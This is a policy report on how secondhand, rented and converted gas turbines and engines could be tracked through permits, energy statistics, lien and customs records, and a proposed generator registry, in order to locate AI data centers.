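In January 2026, EIA estimated that the engines of about 4,000 retired military aircraft at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona could provide up to 40,000 MW. EIA described this as theoretical capacity and did not assess whether anyone could deploy it. News reports have repeated the figure as a sign of how much power is available at the base.

EIA began with the base's March 2025 inventory and assumed that every aircraft still had its original engines. It left out turbojets, an old and very inefficient type, and engines with afterburners, whose structure differs from that of engines normally used to generate electricity. For the remaining turbofans, it used the relationship between GE's CF6 aircraft engine and the LM6000 as a guide to how much electricity each could produce. For helicopter and propeller engines, it used their power ratings. The results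 were:

- turbofans: about 32,000 MW
- propeller aircraft engines (2,300): up to 7,300 MW
- helicopter engines (1,100): about 1,600 MW

These total 40,900 MW, which EIA rounds down. The helicopter engines average less than 1.5 MW each, and EIA notes that removing and connecting one could cost more than its capacity is worth. A diesel generator of the same size would probably be much more efficient. The turbofans are more promising, but they have been in storage for more than a decade on average, and the Air Force may need some of them for parts or other missions.

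A turbofan also needs a proven conversion design. ProEnergy spent seven years and $115 million on the PE6000 program and uses only one type of core to keep engineering and maintenance simple. Converting the other types at the base would require adapting the turbine section, combustor and controls for each, then finding enough identical engines to justify the expense. Most of the 32,000 MW will probably never generate electricity.

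The table compares the stocks that companies and agencies cite with the amounts that converters have planned or sold. The capacities assume 50 MW per CF6-80C2 and 25 MW per CFM56.

| Stock or supply | Capacity | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| All CFM56 engines ever produced (over 22,000) | about 550 GW | Many still fly, and others no longer exist |
| CF6-80C2 engines that may retire within ten years (about 1,000) | about 50 GW | Cargo airlines want them too |
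| Military engines at Davis-Monthan | up to 40 GW | Theoretical |
| CFM56 engines owned by FTAI (over 1,000) | about 25 GW | FTAI also supplies airlines |
| FTAI's planned output capacity (over 100 units a year) | about 2.5 GW a year | Not yet achieved |
| FTAI units under contract for 2027 and 2028 (over 100) | about 2.5 GW over two years | Not yet delivered |
| Crusoe's PE6000 order (13 units) | 650 MW | Due by summer 2027 |

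FTAI's contracts average about 1.25 GW a year. That is roughly 7 percent of the 17 GW that analysts at Jefferies, an investment bank, expect American data centers to need from gas turbines in 2026. They think this demand could more than triple by 2028, which would reduce the share to less than 3 percent. Noor Qureshi of Enverus, an energy research company, told Reuters that the secondary market as a whole was unlikely to make up for a meaningful share of the delays. Even so, 1.25 GW could power about 960,000 H100s.

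### What limits the supply

Converters compete with airlines for the same engines. The CF6 is the leading engine for new and converted wide-body freighters, according to GE Aerospace's *CF6 Engine family*, so an engine removed from a passenger jet may still fly cargo for years. FTAI planned to produce 1,200 CFM56 modules (the large sections that make up an engine) in 2026, mainly for its aviation business. If airlines pay more than data centers, FTAI has good reason to use its engines and workshop time for aviation instead.

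Overhaul and testing take specialized equipment. ProEnergy has a 60 MW load bank that lets it run an engine at full power without supplying a customer. It calls its test site in Sedalia, Missouri, the only independent one of its kind for the PE6000 and two LM6000 models. Relying on one site could slow production if orders rise quickly, but it could also help a monitor, because ProEnergy already records each engine's identity, condition and output there.

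Waiting for parts can delay a sale even when the engine is available. A company converting an aircraft engine needs compressor blades, combustors and fuel nozzles, and the finished plant needs generators and exhaust controls from suppliers that new turbine buyers also use. ProEnergy has reduced its dependence on outside suppliers by making more parts itself. Buyers of older industrial turbines may have fewer choices. Aurora Tenorio of Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, told Reuters that overhauled turbines can have unclear maintenance histories, limited life left and weak long-term servicing.

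An incomplete history makes a used unit riskier to buy and harder for monitors to identify. Overhauls replace parts, and engine shops often exchange whole modules, so a converted unit may contain components from several engines. Aviation records may cover an engine for as long as it flies, but they are of limited use if nobody links the engine's old serial number to the generator set.

Permits can stop a project after the turbines are ready. In Mississippi, the Southern Environmental Law Center has challenged the state's approval of xAI's turbines, arguing that the manufacturer has not documented that they meet limits on formaldehyde and other pollutants. A buyer who finds an engine within months may still have to wait for a gas connection or an air permit. These requirements reduce how much secondhand capacity will operate, but they can also help monitors find it.

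### The Siemens turbines in Crimea

A buyer can also falsely claim that a turbine came from the secondary market. In the summer of 2016, Siemens delivered four gas turbine sets to Technopromexport, a Russian state-owned company, for a planned power station at Taman in southern Russia. In July 2017, Siemens said it had credible information that all four had been modified and taken to Crimea, in breach of the delivery contract. The European Union had banned the supply of such equipment to Crimea after Russia annexed it in 2014.

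Technopromexport said it had bought the turbines for its Crimean power stations on the secondary market and Russian companies had modernized them. The European Union rejected that account and imposed sanctions in August 2017, listing two companies called Technopromexport. One had bought the turbines from Siemens and transferred them to the other, which moved them to Crimea. The turbines had changed owners, but only between related companies, and they had never generated power at Taman.

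The Siemens order identified the manufacturer, the model, the number of turbines, the first buyer and the declared site, Taman. That was enough to raise suspicion when similar turbines appeared in Crimea. But the order did not record the transfer or the move, and it could not show whether the buyer had ever intended to use the turbines at Taman. Even a heavy-duty turbine is fairly easy to redirect before installation.

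The turbines were SGT5-2000Es, which dealers sell secondhand, so the model alone could not disprove Technopromexport's explanation. USP&E's list includes 735 MW of unused SGT5-2000Es from 2012 and 420 MW of used ones from 2010. Siemens knew the serial numbers of the four it had delivered, so an inspector who could read the original numbers on the machines in Crimea could have tested the claim. Without access to the machines, a monitor would have needed a record of the transfer between the two companies or the shipment to Crimea.

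## Records that follow a generator after its first sale

Several organizations keep records of a generator after its first sale, for different reasons. An air agency needs to know what it emits, and a lender needs to be able to repossess it. Anyone tracking generators has to combine these records, starting with air permits, because a permit connects equipment to a site and often exists before the equipment arrives.

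### The federal emission standard

Two kinds of air rule apply to a gas turbine in the United States, and news reports sometimes confuse them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national emission limits for turbines. A developer usually also needs a construction permit for the site. State and local agencies issue most air permits for data centers, according to EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*.

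EPA's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) rewrote the national emission limits in January 2026. Its new standards, called subpart KKKKa, cover turbines whose construction, modification or reconstruction began after December 13, 2024, so many turbines in rental fleets remain under older standards. An overhaul can bring a used turbine under the new standards if the replacement parts cost more than half as much as a comparable new installation.

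The rule also created a class for temporary turbines, and EPA added the same class to the standards that cover most older machines. A turbine qualifies if it can burn no more than 850 million British thermal units of fuel an hour, which is about 249 MW of heat. That limit is also the upper bound of EPA's middle size group. EPA knows of no new turbine in that group with an efficiency above 38 percent, so the limit corresponds to at most about 95 MW of electricity. A TM2500 produces little more than a third of that. The limit applies to each turbine, and the class doesn't cap the number of turbines at a site.

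An owner can keep a temporary turbine at one location for up to 24 months. The 24 months begin when the turbine starts operating, include any time it is idle, and do not restart if the owner moves the turbine within the site. If the turbine stays longer, EPA treats it as never having been temporary, and the owner may be liable for violations during the first 24 months too. The owner can't extend the period by swapping in another temporary turbine, but a temporary turbine can replace permanent equipment while that equipment is out of service for maintenance.

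Owners of temporary turbines have much less to report. They must keep a manufacturer's certificate on site showing that each turbine meets the nitrogen oxide limit, which is 25 parts per million when burning natural gas. For a turbine more than five years old, they also need proof of a performance test within the past five years. Other turbines must generally repeat the test within 14 months, according to a July correction to EPA's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026). The correction makes clear that the temporary class is optional, so a rented turbine that complies with the ordinary standards may still be moved off site after a year.

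The documents kept on site should connect a particular turbine to its current location, but they are useful mainly to inspectors because outside analysts can't read them. The ban on swaps is hard to enforce without serial numbers, because one TM2500 looks much like another in a satellite image. An inspector would need to know which turbines were there on an earlier visit and when each one started. A turbine that leaves on time can begin another 24 months at a different site, and the rule does not require a public record connecting the two stays.

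### State construction permits

A construction permit usually lists the site, the applicant, the type of equipment and its capacity. The permit for the Baudouin engines at Abilene also listed the manufacturer. Permits do not normally include serial numbers, because the machines may not have arrived or been built yet. The applicant may be the owner, the operator or a company set up for the project, so the permit may identify neither the generator's legal owner nor the user of its power.

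Large plants often have permits for "minor" sources of pollution. An owner can qualify by accepting an enforceable limit on emissions, and can meet it by cleaning the exhaust or running the machines for fewer hours. Harder (2026), in *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers*, reports that one VoltaGrid permit limits nitrogen oxides to 49.97 tons a year, just below the local major-source threshold of 50 tons. Environmental groups have threatened to sue over the project, alleging that companies are limiting or dividing projects to qualify for minor-source permits. Neither VoltaGrid nor Vantage responded to Harder's request for comment.

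The capacity such a limit allows depends on how clean the exhaust is. At 25 ppm, the federal rule's alternative limit for a temporary gas turbine is 1.2 pounds of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour. Exhaust treatment that cut emissions to 5 ppm would lower the rate to about 0.24 pounds. The table shows how much power turbines could supply around the clock at those rates, including under the 250-ton threshold that commonly applies to simple gas turbines in areas that meet air quality standards.

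| Annual limit | Continuous output at 25 ppm | Continuous output at 5 ppm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tons | about 9.5 MW | about 48 MW |
| 250 tons | about 48 MW | about 238 MW |

A 100 MW supply could therefore have a minor-source permit in many parts of the country, and a monitor who searched only major-source permits would miss it. A limit set just below a threshold also suggests that the plant could emit more without the limit, so the plant's installed capacity is worth checking.

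Minor-source permits can cover large numbers of backup generators. A Sierra Club investigation found 10,500 diesel generators at data centers in Northern Virginia, totaling nearly 27 GW, or about 2.6 MW each on average, according to CleanTechnica's *EPA Proposes Air Pollution Exemption “Deal” for Data Centers* (2026). Amazon's minor-source permits alone allow its generators there to emit 4,200 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The Sierra Club is campaigning against EPA's proposals, but much of its count should be checkable against state permits. As at Abilene, emergency generator capacity is a poor measure of computing capacity.

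Permits for minor sources may become harder to find. In the summer of 2026, EPA proposed to end the federal requirement that states notify the public and seek comment before issuing these permits. States could keep their own requirements, according to Marketplace's *Proposed EPA rollbacks could nix public comment requirements for data centers* (2026). EPA says the proposal doesn't change emission standards. Mike Koerber, a former EPA official, expects residents of some states to learn nothing about new data centers while neighboring states keep their oversight. EPA expects to finish the rule in 2027, according to Boston 25 News' *EPA proposal could leave the public in the dark*.

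If it does, a regulator will still have the permits, but an outside analyst may have to request them under a state's public records law, which is much harder without knowing that a project exists. The delay could also vary greatly between states. Without a public notice, which gives warning before construction, an analyst might not request a permit until satellite images show the finished plant.

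EPA has also encouraged states to simplify permits for temporary turbines, for example by writing one general permit that many sites can use. Such a permit could give monitors a more uniform record than individual applications do if it requires each owner to register the turbines and their location, but it could produce no record if owners only have to meet published conditions.

The January rule also exempts turbines that are not major sources from federal operating (Title V) permits. These permits normally require regular compliance reports, which can show that a plant is still operating years after construction. Headwaters Wire's *EPA denies one petition, partially denies another on turbine emission standards* (2026) reports that EPA agreed in December 2026 to reconsider a permitting exemption for some non-major sources, apparently this one. The exemption remains in effect in the meantime.

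Another proposal would let developers of major sources lay certain foundations and put up building shells before they had a construction permit, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers and Air Quality*. Some permits would then provide less advance notice of new sites. Satellite images might reveal those sites first, and the permits would help to identify their generators later.

The same article describes the temporary class as giving turbines relief from both construction permitting and the full emission standard. EPA's text supports a narrower reading. A state can leave temporary emissions out of part of its air quality analysis for a large project, but the class does not itself exempt turbines from needing a permit.

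### The dispute over nonroad engines

A portable piston engine can already avoid stationary-source permitting. If it stays at one location for no more than 12 months, EPA generally treats it as a nonroad engine, a category that also includes construction equipment engines. The manufacturer certifies the engine's emissions before selling it, and the site does not need a construction permit for them. Replacing the engine with another that does the same job does not restart the 12 months. Kodiak's six-year supply to a West Texas data center, for example, should need a permit, but a six-month rental may not.

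EPA has historically treated gas turbines as stationary even when they are mounted on trailers. That position came into dispute over xAI's turbines in Memphis, which the Southern Environmental Law Center argued xAI had wrongly classified as nonroad engines. xAI relied on a local rule that let generators run for up to 364 days without a permit. Trailer-mounted turbines were already subject to the federal emission standard before EPA's January rule, and state and local agencies still issue the permits. Jacobs, in *EPA shuts down xAI's off-grid turbine loophole at Colossus data center*, instead presented the rule as the end of the dispute and wrote that local permits would no longer be enough.

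In the January rule, EPA wrote an exclusion for portable turbines from the stationary emission standard, but it would take effect only after EPA adopted nonroad emission standards and a certification process for them. Under the current definition, an engine covered by a stationary emission standard can't be a nonroad engine. If EPA had exempted portable turbines immediately, they could have become nonroad engines. EPA had no nonroad standards for turbines, so they might then have faced no federal emission limit.

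EPA has considered adopting those standards but does not appear to have done so by early December 2026. *'Mobile' Sources For On-Site Generation May Be A Risky Bet* (Collins and Boudreau, 2026) reports that EPA's air chief, Aaron Szabo, confirmed on March 31 that the agency was considering treating large on-site turbines and diesel generators as mobile sources. In September, John Walke of the Natural Resources Defense Council told Harder that senior EPA officials had said a hasty proposal was under way. An EPA spokesperson referred Harder to the January rule. No such proposal appeared among the upcoming actions on EPA's data center page, updated on October 1, or among the three issues EPA agreed to reconsider in December.

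If EPA adopts the standards, construction permitting will no longer apply to qualifying turbines, according to the law firm Clark Hill. A monitor would then lose the record that is usually the first to show publicly where a rented turbine will run. EPA would gain certification records from manufacturers, which would identify turbine models but not necessarily customers or sites. Commenters also warned EPA about the air quality effects of running many temporary turbines together. A monitor most needs to find these large groups, so a requirement to report them would help with both tracking turbines and protecting air quality.

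### Energy statistics

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) collects data on individual generators through Form EIA-860. The 1 MW reporting threshold applies to a site's combined capacity, so a plant with five 210 kW engines is large enough to report. The form covers existing plants and planned ones expected to start operating within a few years.

The form's instructions also limit it to plants where the generators, or the facility they serve, are connected to the grid and can draw power from it or deliver power to it. A plant behind the meter at a grid-connected data center therefore has to report even if it never exports electricity, but a fully islanded plant of any size does not. EIA renews the form about every three years, so a monitor should check the latest instructions for this condition.

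The form lists the location, operator, owners, type of generator, capacity and starting date for the plants it covers. It also includes an industry code for the plant's main purpose, which can indicate data processing but does not identify a customer. It does not record gas turbines' serial numbers. If a rental company moves a TM2500 from Texas to Ohio, the data may show one generator leaving service and another starting, with nothing to connect the two entries.

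EIA usually publishes final annual data in the autumn of the following year. A generator that starts in January 2026 may not appear in the final annual file until September 2027, about 20 months later. The monthly version has a delay of roughly two months and also lists planned units. It is the better source for mobile equipment, though a short rental could still end before anyone notices it.

EPA's Acid Rain Program can provide more frequent data on plants that are already running. It generally covers generators above 25 MW that produce electricity for sale, and EPA publishes their hourly emissions and output. These data could show when a data center began drawing power and whether its load was constant. But EPA (2026) clarified in July that the program does not apply to plants that are not connected to a public grid. These islanded plants are therefore missing from both EIA's generator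 survey and EPA's hourly data, so construction permits are the main public record of them.

### California's register of portable equipment

The California Air Resources Board runs a registration program for portable engines. An owner can register an engine of 50 horsepower (about 37 kW) or more and then use it across the state without a separate permit from each local air district. Registration requires details such as the engine's manufacturer, model and serial number, so it links a particular machine to its owner.

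The program is for piston engines. It generally excludes equipment covered by federal standards for stationary sources, which is a second reason trailer-mounted gas turbines should not qualify. It also isn't meant for generators that provide a building's normal power, apart from uses such as outages and electrical upgrades. An engine no longer counts as portable after more than 12 months in one place. A large AI site that relied on engines every day should have ordinary local permits instead.

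The register is best for identifying engines that rental companies keep in California. It lists the owner and serial number, but the engine may be anywhere in the state and the customer may change every week. An inspector who finds a listed serial number at a data center can use the register to identify the owner, but an analyst who starts with a site and has no access to the machine cannot.

### Securities and lien filings

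A securities filing can identify the owner and customer long before a generator arrives. An American listed company must normally announce a major agreement outside its ordinary business within four business days, and may have to publish the contract later. It can redact details it treats as confidential if they are not important to investors. The Hatchbo filing, for example, gave the owner and customer but not the site. Whether a company must announce a deal depends on the deal's importance to the company, not its size in megawatts, so a small supplier might have to announce a 100 MW rental that a large manufacturer would not.

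A lien filing protects a lender's claim on equipment if the borrower fails to pay. In most of the United States, a lender files a short notice, called a UCC-1 financing statement, with the state where the borrower is legally organized. The notice gives the names and addresses of the borrower and lender and describes the property. Anyone can search these notices, sometimes for a fee. There is no minimum size, and lenders often file before delivery or within weeks of it.

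Some notices list generators by model and serial number, which makes them unusually useful for tracking resales, but the law does not normally require that much detail. A lender to a rental company can claim all of the company's equipment in one sentence, without listing any turbines. State indexes are organized mainly by borrower, so an analyst usually has to search by company name rather than by serial number. Some commercial data companies compile the equipment details into databases that are easier to search.

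Leases can appear in the same index. A rental company may file a notice naming its customer, in case a court later decides that the lease was really a sale on credit. If the customer is a project company such as Hatchbo, the notice might connect it to particular turbines, but the address given is often only a mailing address. A lender may also file a notice in county land records if the generator will become attached to the property, and that notice describes the land. Such a filing is more likely for a turbine on a foundation than for one on a trailer.

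Liens show financial claims, not current ownership or use. A lien notice generally lasts five years unless the lender renews it, and it can stay in the index after the borrower has repaid the loan. If the buyer pays from its own funds, there may be no notice. A monitor should therefore treat a lien as a reason to look for a sale contract or permit, not as proof that the machine is still at the borrower's site.

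Converted aircraft engines can have better financial records, because an international treaty lets lenders and lessors record their interests in large aircraft engines in a public registry searchable by serial number. The registry may show who had a claim on an engine before its conversion. It will not show where the engine later generates power, so it helps only if the converter's records link the old engine to the new generator.

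### Customs records

Customs data show equipment only when it crosses a border. Countries use the same basic codes, but the right code depends on whether the shipment contains an engine, a turbine or a complete generator:

- 8411.81 and 8411.82: gas turbines of up to 5 MW and above 5 MW, respectively
- 8502.13: diesel generator sets above 375 kilovolt-amperes
- 8502.20: generator sets with spark-ignition engines, such as most gas engines
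- 8502.39: other generator sets, including those with gas turbines

A mobile turbine shipped with its generator may appear under customs code 8502.39, while a turbine shipped alone would usually appear under 8411.82. An aircraft engine imported for conversion may appear under an aircraft engine code. An analyst who searched only for gas turbines could miss both the complete generator and the aircraft engine. The codes also don't normally separate new machines from used ones.

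The United States publishes monthly import totals by product code and country, usually five or six weeks after the month ends. The totals can show a surge in supply, but not who the buyer is. Records of sea shipments are more detailed and often give the sender, the receiver and a description of the cargo. But importers can ask the government to keep their names confidential, and the listed receiver may be a packager or freight company. These public records don't include truck shipments from Mexico, so generators that IGSA sent to Texas by road would be missing. A sale between two American companies leaves no customs record.

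### Service contracts and remote monitoring

Service records come closest to identifying a generator and showing where it is now. A technician needs the serial number to order the right parts and the address to make a visit. Remote monitoring can also show whether the generator is running and how much power it produces, often within minutes.

Service records are private. Investors may learn the total value of a manufacturer's service contracts, or the share of its machines under contract, but not where each machine is. Because manufacturers service only some of their machines, a regulator with the power to request these records would also have to ask independent workshops and rental companies.

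Major overhauls can be about four years apart even for a turbine that runs continuously, so a record based only on them could be several years old. Remote monitoring is much more current, but a generator's output does not show who uses the power. A technician may know only which company pays for the service.

### Where the answers change abroad

The European Union has a more consistent record of small plants. Its rules for medium combustion plants cover those with a heat input capacity of 1 to 50 MW, and national authorities must keep public registers of them. In a gas engine, 1 MW of heat input produces roughly 0.4 MW of electricity. The registers list each plant's operator, location, fuel and industry, and they include plants without a grid connection. New plants must register or obtain a permit before they operate, while some older ones below 5 MW of heat input have until 2029.

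European registers can miss mobile generators because the medium-plant rules exclude engines that EU law regulates as nonroad mobile machinery. The rules also do not require a serial number, so a public entry can show that a stationary generator is at a data center without showing where it came from. Separate permitting rules cover larger plants.

In Ontario, Canada, the law on secured loans also covers leases of more than a year, so rental companies have a strong reason to register them. Australia has a similar rule for most leases of more than two years. A long rental is therefore more likely to leave a notice naming the customer in Ontario or Australia than in the United States. In England and Wales, lenders register many claims against companies at Companies House, usually within 21 days, but an ordinary equipment lease does not appear there.

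Customs and securities records can reveal less outside the United States. European customs authorities generally publish trade totals without naming importers. Listed companies in the EU must announce important information promptly but do not usually have to publish the contract. A foreign rental like Hatchbo's might therefore be known only from a short announcement.

### One 100 MW supply in every record

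At 1.3 kW per chip, 100 MW could power about 77,000 H100s. The table covers four ways to supply that much power to an American data center, with no spares: three new LM2500XPRESS turbines, three rented TM2500s that stay for less than 24 months, seven used 14.5 MW Solar turbines, or 67 small rented gas-engine generators of 1.5 MW each.

| Record | New turbines | Rented turbines | Used turbines | Small engines |
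|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's order | Model, and sometimes the buyer | Rental company or an earlier owner | First owner, possibly years ago | Packager or dealer |
| State construction permit | Site, applicant and equipment | Site, applicant and equipment, under current rules | Site, applicant and equipment | The same for long stays, possibly nothing for 12 months or less |
| Federal temporary-turbine documents | None if permanent | Each turbine, visible to an inspector on site | Only if temporary | None |
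| Form EIA-860, grid-connected site | Site, owner and capacity | Site, owner and capacity | Site, owner and capacity | Site, owner and capacity |
| Form EIA-860, islanded site | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| California registration | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Serial number and owner, for eligible uses in California |
| Securities filing | Buyer, if listed and the deal is important enough | Rental company and perhaps its customer, if listed | Buyer, if listed and the deal is important enough | Rental company and perhaps its customer, if listed |
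| Lien filing | Buyer and perhaps serial numbers, if financed | Rental company, and sometimes its customer | New owner and perhaps serial numbers, if financed | Usually the rental company's whole fleet |
| Customs record | Importer, if imported by sea | Importer, if it arrived from abroad by sea | Importer, if the resale crossed a border by sea | Often the packager, if imported by sea |
| Service or monitoring record | Serial number and site, but private | Serial number, site and customer, but private | Serial number and site if under contract, but private | Serial number, site and customer, but private |

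For the three turbine supplies, the construction permit is the best public starting point, and would be most useful if later updated with serial numbers. Lien filings might then connect some machines to their owners. The user's name is the hardest to find in all four cases, because a project company can apply for the permit, sign the lease and receive the equipment.

Engines rented for a short time at an islanded site leave the weakest public record. They may need no construction permit and do not have to appear in EIA's data, and a lien may cover the rental company's whole fleet without listing them. Someone could still see 67 generators in a satellite image. The rental company could immediately give a regulator their serial numbers and location, but the regulator would first need to know which company to ask.

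## What a generator registry or dealer-reporting rule would have to contain

If suppliers had to report without being asked, a regulator would not need to know in advance which company had equipped a site. A fleet registry would list each generator by serial number, with its owner, user and location, and someone would have to update the entry whenever one of those changed. Dealer reports would be simpler. Dealers, brokers and rental companies would report large sales, leases and moves, or small ones that add up to a large total.

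A generator registry for finding AI sites may be a new idea. Koopmanschap and Barten categorized the policies in eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven proposals include a registry of chip locations and five include monitoring of power consumption, but none of the categories is a generator registry. The categories are broad, so a proposal could still mention generator records in passing, and someone may have suggested a registry elsewhere. A regulator would probably have to borrow most of the design from registries of other equipment.

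### Which machines to include

The simplest rule sets a minimum size for each machine, but it can miss a large site that runs on many small ones. A site with 100,000 H100s needs 130 MW. Three 48 MW turbines, the original rating of ProEnergy's converted aircraft engine, would supply 144 MW, and 87 engines of 1.5 MW would supply 130.5 MW. The table applies several possible rules to both options, assuming no spares.

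| Rule | Three 48 MW turbines | 87 engines of 1.5 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Report each unit above 25 MW | All three | None |
| Report each unit above 10 MW | All three | None |
| Report each unit above 1 MW | All three | All 87 |
| Report a site above 25 MW in total | From the first turbine | From the 17th engine |
| Report a site above 10 MW in total | From the first turbine | From the seventh engine |

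A reporting threshold of 1 MW per unit would cover the engines used for AI, but it would also cover many more that have nothing to do with AI. In 2016, manufacturers took about 2,500 orders in North America for engines between 1 and 3.5 MW. If engines last 20 years, that rate implies about 50,000 in service, and the market has grown since.

A threshold based on a site's total capacity avoids this problem because it ignores the size of each machine. At 1.3 kW per chip, 10 MW could power about 7,700 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten also consider satellite detection reliable above that size, so an analyst could check most reports against an image. A lower threshold would help find the sites that satellites miss, but it would also cover many more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide above 0.1 MW, at least seven times as many as above 10 MW,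 and that estimate excludes factories and hospitals. The regulator would still have to lower the threshold over time as chips become more efficient.

The rule also needs to define a site. Developers often set up a separate company for each building, so adding up generators by owner could make one campus look like several small plants. A safer definition would include all the machines that serve the same campus or share a gas or electrical connection, whoever owns them.

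Backup generators, such as the emergency engines at Abilene, need a separate total. But an owner can change an engine's role without moving it, so the rule should require a notice of the change and a yearly reading of the engine's hour meter. An engine that runs all year would add far more hours to its meter than a hospital's backup set.

Site totals alone would miss generators between rentals. A rental company with more than 10 MW should therefore register its whole fleet, including small units and those in storage. The 87 engines would then already be in the registry when a customer leased them.

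### Which serial number to use

A generator set usually has at least three serial numbers, for the engine, the electric generator and the complete package. Workshops sometimes swap engines during repairs, as ProEnergy did for one utility, so the engine's number, the obvious choice for identifying a turbine set, may not stay with the set. The electric generator may stay in place longer, but an owner can replace it too. Many companies, some of them small, issue package numbers, and dealers add their own stock numbers.

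The registry should issue a permanent number for the complete set, to be fixed to the frame, and list the engine and electric generator under that number, with dates. After an engine swap, the set keeps its number and only the component entry changes. Each component entry should also give the manufacturer and model, as the International Registry of Mobile Assets does for aircraft engines, because two manufacturers can use the same serial number.

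A registry should record capacity for each turbine set, not for each engine. If a company owned three 48 MW turbine sets and one spare engine, a registry that counted engines would record 192 MW, although the company could generate only 144 MW.

### Which events to report, and who reports them

| Event | What changes in the registry | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| First delivery or import | New entry | Manufacturer, packager or importer |
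| Conversion of an aircraft engine | New entry, with the engine's old serial number | Converter |
| Sale | Owner | Seller and buyer |
| Lease | Customer | Rental company |
| Move, including to storage | Location | Owner or rental company |
| Supply to a new end user | User | Site operator |
| Overhaul or engine swap | Component numbers | Workshop |
| Export | Machine leaves the national total | Exporter |
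| Scrapping | Entry closes | Owner and scrapyard |

For rented machines, reporting moves matters more than reporting leases, because a lease such as Hatchbo's may not settle where the turbines will run. Rental companies would also have to report moves quickly, since a yearly return might miss an entire rental. A deadline of about a week would be practical, because they already have to arrange the trucks.

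The rule should cover transfers between related companies as well as ordinary sales, since the turbines that reached Crimea had passed between two companies named Technopromexport. It should also cover the sale of a company that owns generators, such as Elon Musk's purchase of APR Energy. Requiring both the seller and the buyer to report each sale would expose mistakes and reduce reliance on brokers.

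The end user is the hardest field to fill in. A rental company may know only the project company that signed the lease, so the site operator should have to report the end user and its parent company. Without the parent company, the entry for Solaris's turbines might read "Hatchbo, LLC", which is already public.

### Who may see the data

The regulator needs every field, but publishing them all would be controversial. Guests can run every kind of search in the aircraft registry, according to the International Registry of Mobile Assets. This helps lenders, who need to find earlier claims on an engine before they accept it as security. Rental companies have more to lose, because competitors could see when a customer's lease was about to end. Publishing generators' exact locations might also help someone planning to sabotage a data center.

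Access could depend on what each group needs:

- the public would see each site's operator, total capacity and type of use
- a lender or buyer with a serial number could check the registered owner and whether the machine had been exported or scrapped
- the regulator and its inspectors would see everything, including the end user and lease dates

The public part would reveal little that is sensitive, since the federal generator survey already gives similar facts about grid-connected plants.

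But if the user's name stays private, journalists and outside researchers, who found many of the known links between generators and AI companies, cannot check it. Publishing the name after a year might satisfy both sides, because by then most sites would be visible and the lease would be less commercially sensitive.

### How each scheme would handle 130 MW

Suppose a rental company leases three 48 MW turbines to a data center. Under either a fleet registry or a dealer-reporting rule, the rental company reports the customer, site and capacity to the regulator. If the customer moves the turbines to another state two years later, the rental company has to update their locations in a fleet registry, but a dealer-reporting rule limited to sales and leases requires no new filing because the lease has not changed.

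The 87 engines are harder for a dealer rule to catch. If one dealer supplies them all, its sales to that customer pass 10 MW with the seventh engine. But a dealer that sells 70 such engines a year is unlikely to have 87 in stock, and a developer in a hurry might buy five or six from each of 15 dealers. No dealer would then sell the developer more than 9 MW, so none would have to report if the threshold applied to each dealer separately.

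The authority therefore has to total the reports itself. Dealers could report every sale or lease above about 1 MW, and the authority would add these up by delivery address and end user over the previous 12 months. American banks must similarly report cash transactions above $10,000 and combine those that they know a customer has made on the same day. At 2016 sales rates, new engines between 1 and 3.5 MW would produce about 2,500 reports a year for all of North America. Resales and rentals would add more, but a small office could handle the total.

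A dealer rule would also miss existing machines until their next reportable transaction. Solaris and APR together had about 2 GW in operation in 2026, and under the longest leases that transaction could be 15 years away. A fleet registry would begin with a census, which takes longer and costs more but covers those turbines.

The most practical approach is probably to start with dealer reports that include serial numbers, and to require a one-time declaration from large rental fleets and sites above 10 MW. The reports would gradually build a registry of the machines that change hands most often, and turbines that stay at one plant for decades could be added later.

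### The balance check

A registry also allows a simple test of whether machines are missing. For any class of generator in one country:

opening stock + new deliveries + imports + conversions − exports − scrapping = units that should be there

The regulator compares the result with the number of units it can locate. The calculation leaves out sales, leases and domestic moves because they don't change the national total. It must count each machine only once, so "new deliveries" means deliveries from domestic factories, and an imported aircraft engine counts only when someone converts it. Nuclear inspectors make a similar calculation for uranium and plutonium.

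The figures in this example are invented. They describe a country's turbines between 20 and 60 MW over one year.

| Item | Units |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,000 |
| New deliveries from domestic factories | + 60 |
| Imports | + 25 |
| Conversions | + 15 |
| Exports | − 20 |
| Scrapping | − 10 |
| Units that should be there | 1,070 |
| Units located | 1,067 |
| Gap | 3 |

Three missing turbines of 48 MW each could supply the 130 MW site. But the gap is only as reliable as the count of the opening stock. If that count could be wrong by 2 percent, or 20 turbines, the true gap could be anywhere from 23 missing turbines to 17 more than expected. An error of 20 turbines is 960 MW, enough for about 740,000 H100s. To notice three missing turbines, the regulator would need to know the opening stock to within 0.3 percent.

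Comparing one year's gap with the next helps because any error in the original stock is the same in both years and cancels out. The remaining errors come from the year's exports and scrapping and from the two counts of located units. Suppose exports and scrapping are each uncertain by three turbines, and each count by two. If these errors are independent, the change in the gap is uncertain by √(3² + 3² + 2² + 2²), or about five turbines. The comparison could then reveal 15 missing turbines, but still not three.

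The method is nearly useless for small engines. With 50,000 engines in service, a 2 percent error is 1,000 engines, more than 11 times the 87 at the example site. The regulator would have to rely on site totals and dealer reports instead.

Serial numbers make the check much stronger because the regulator can compare two lists machine by machine and see which turbines are missing. Manufacturers' production records are a better starting point for the first list than owners' declarations, because they include turbines that nobody has declared. Those turbines would otherwise be absent from both lists, and the comparison would not reveal them. The regulator could then mark each serial number as located, exported, scrapped or unexplained, and ask the last known owner about the unexplained ones. For converted aircraft engines, the regulator would also need the converters' records.

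### What existing registries record

The nearest model for turbines is the aircraft engine registry under the Cape Town Convention, a 2001 treaty on loans and leases of mobile equipment. The treaty's aircraft protocol took effect in March 2006, and ICAO's *Protocol to the Convention on International Interests in Mobile Equipment* lists 84 parties, though others may have joined since. In the United States, the law adopting the treaty lowered the minimum size for recording an aircraft engine as collateral from 750 to 550 horsepower, according to *The Cape Town Treaty*. That is about 410 kW, well below the 1.5 MW of each engine in the example. A low minimum size can therefore work when someone has a reason to register each machine.

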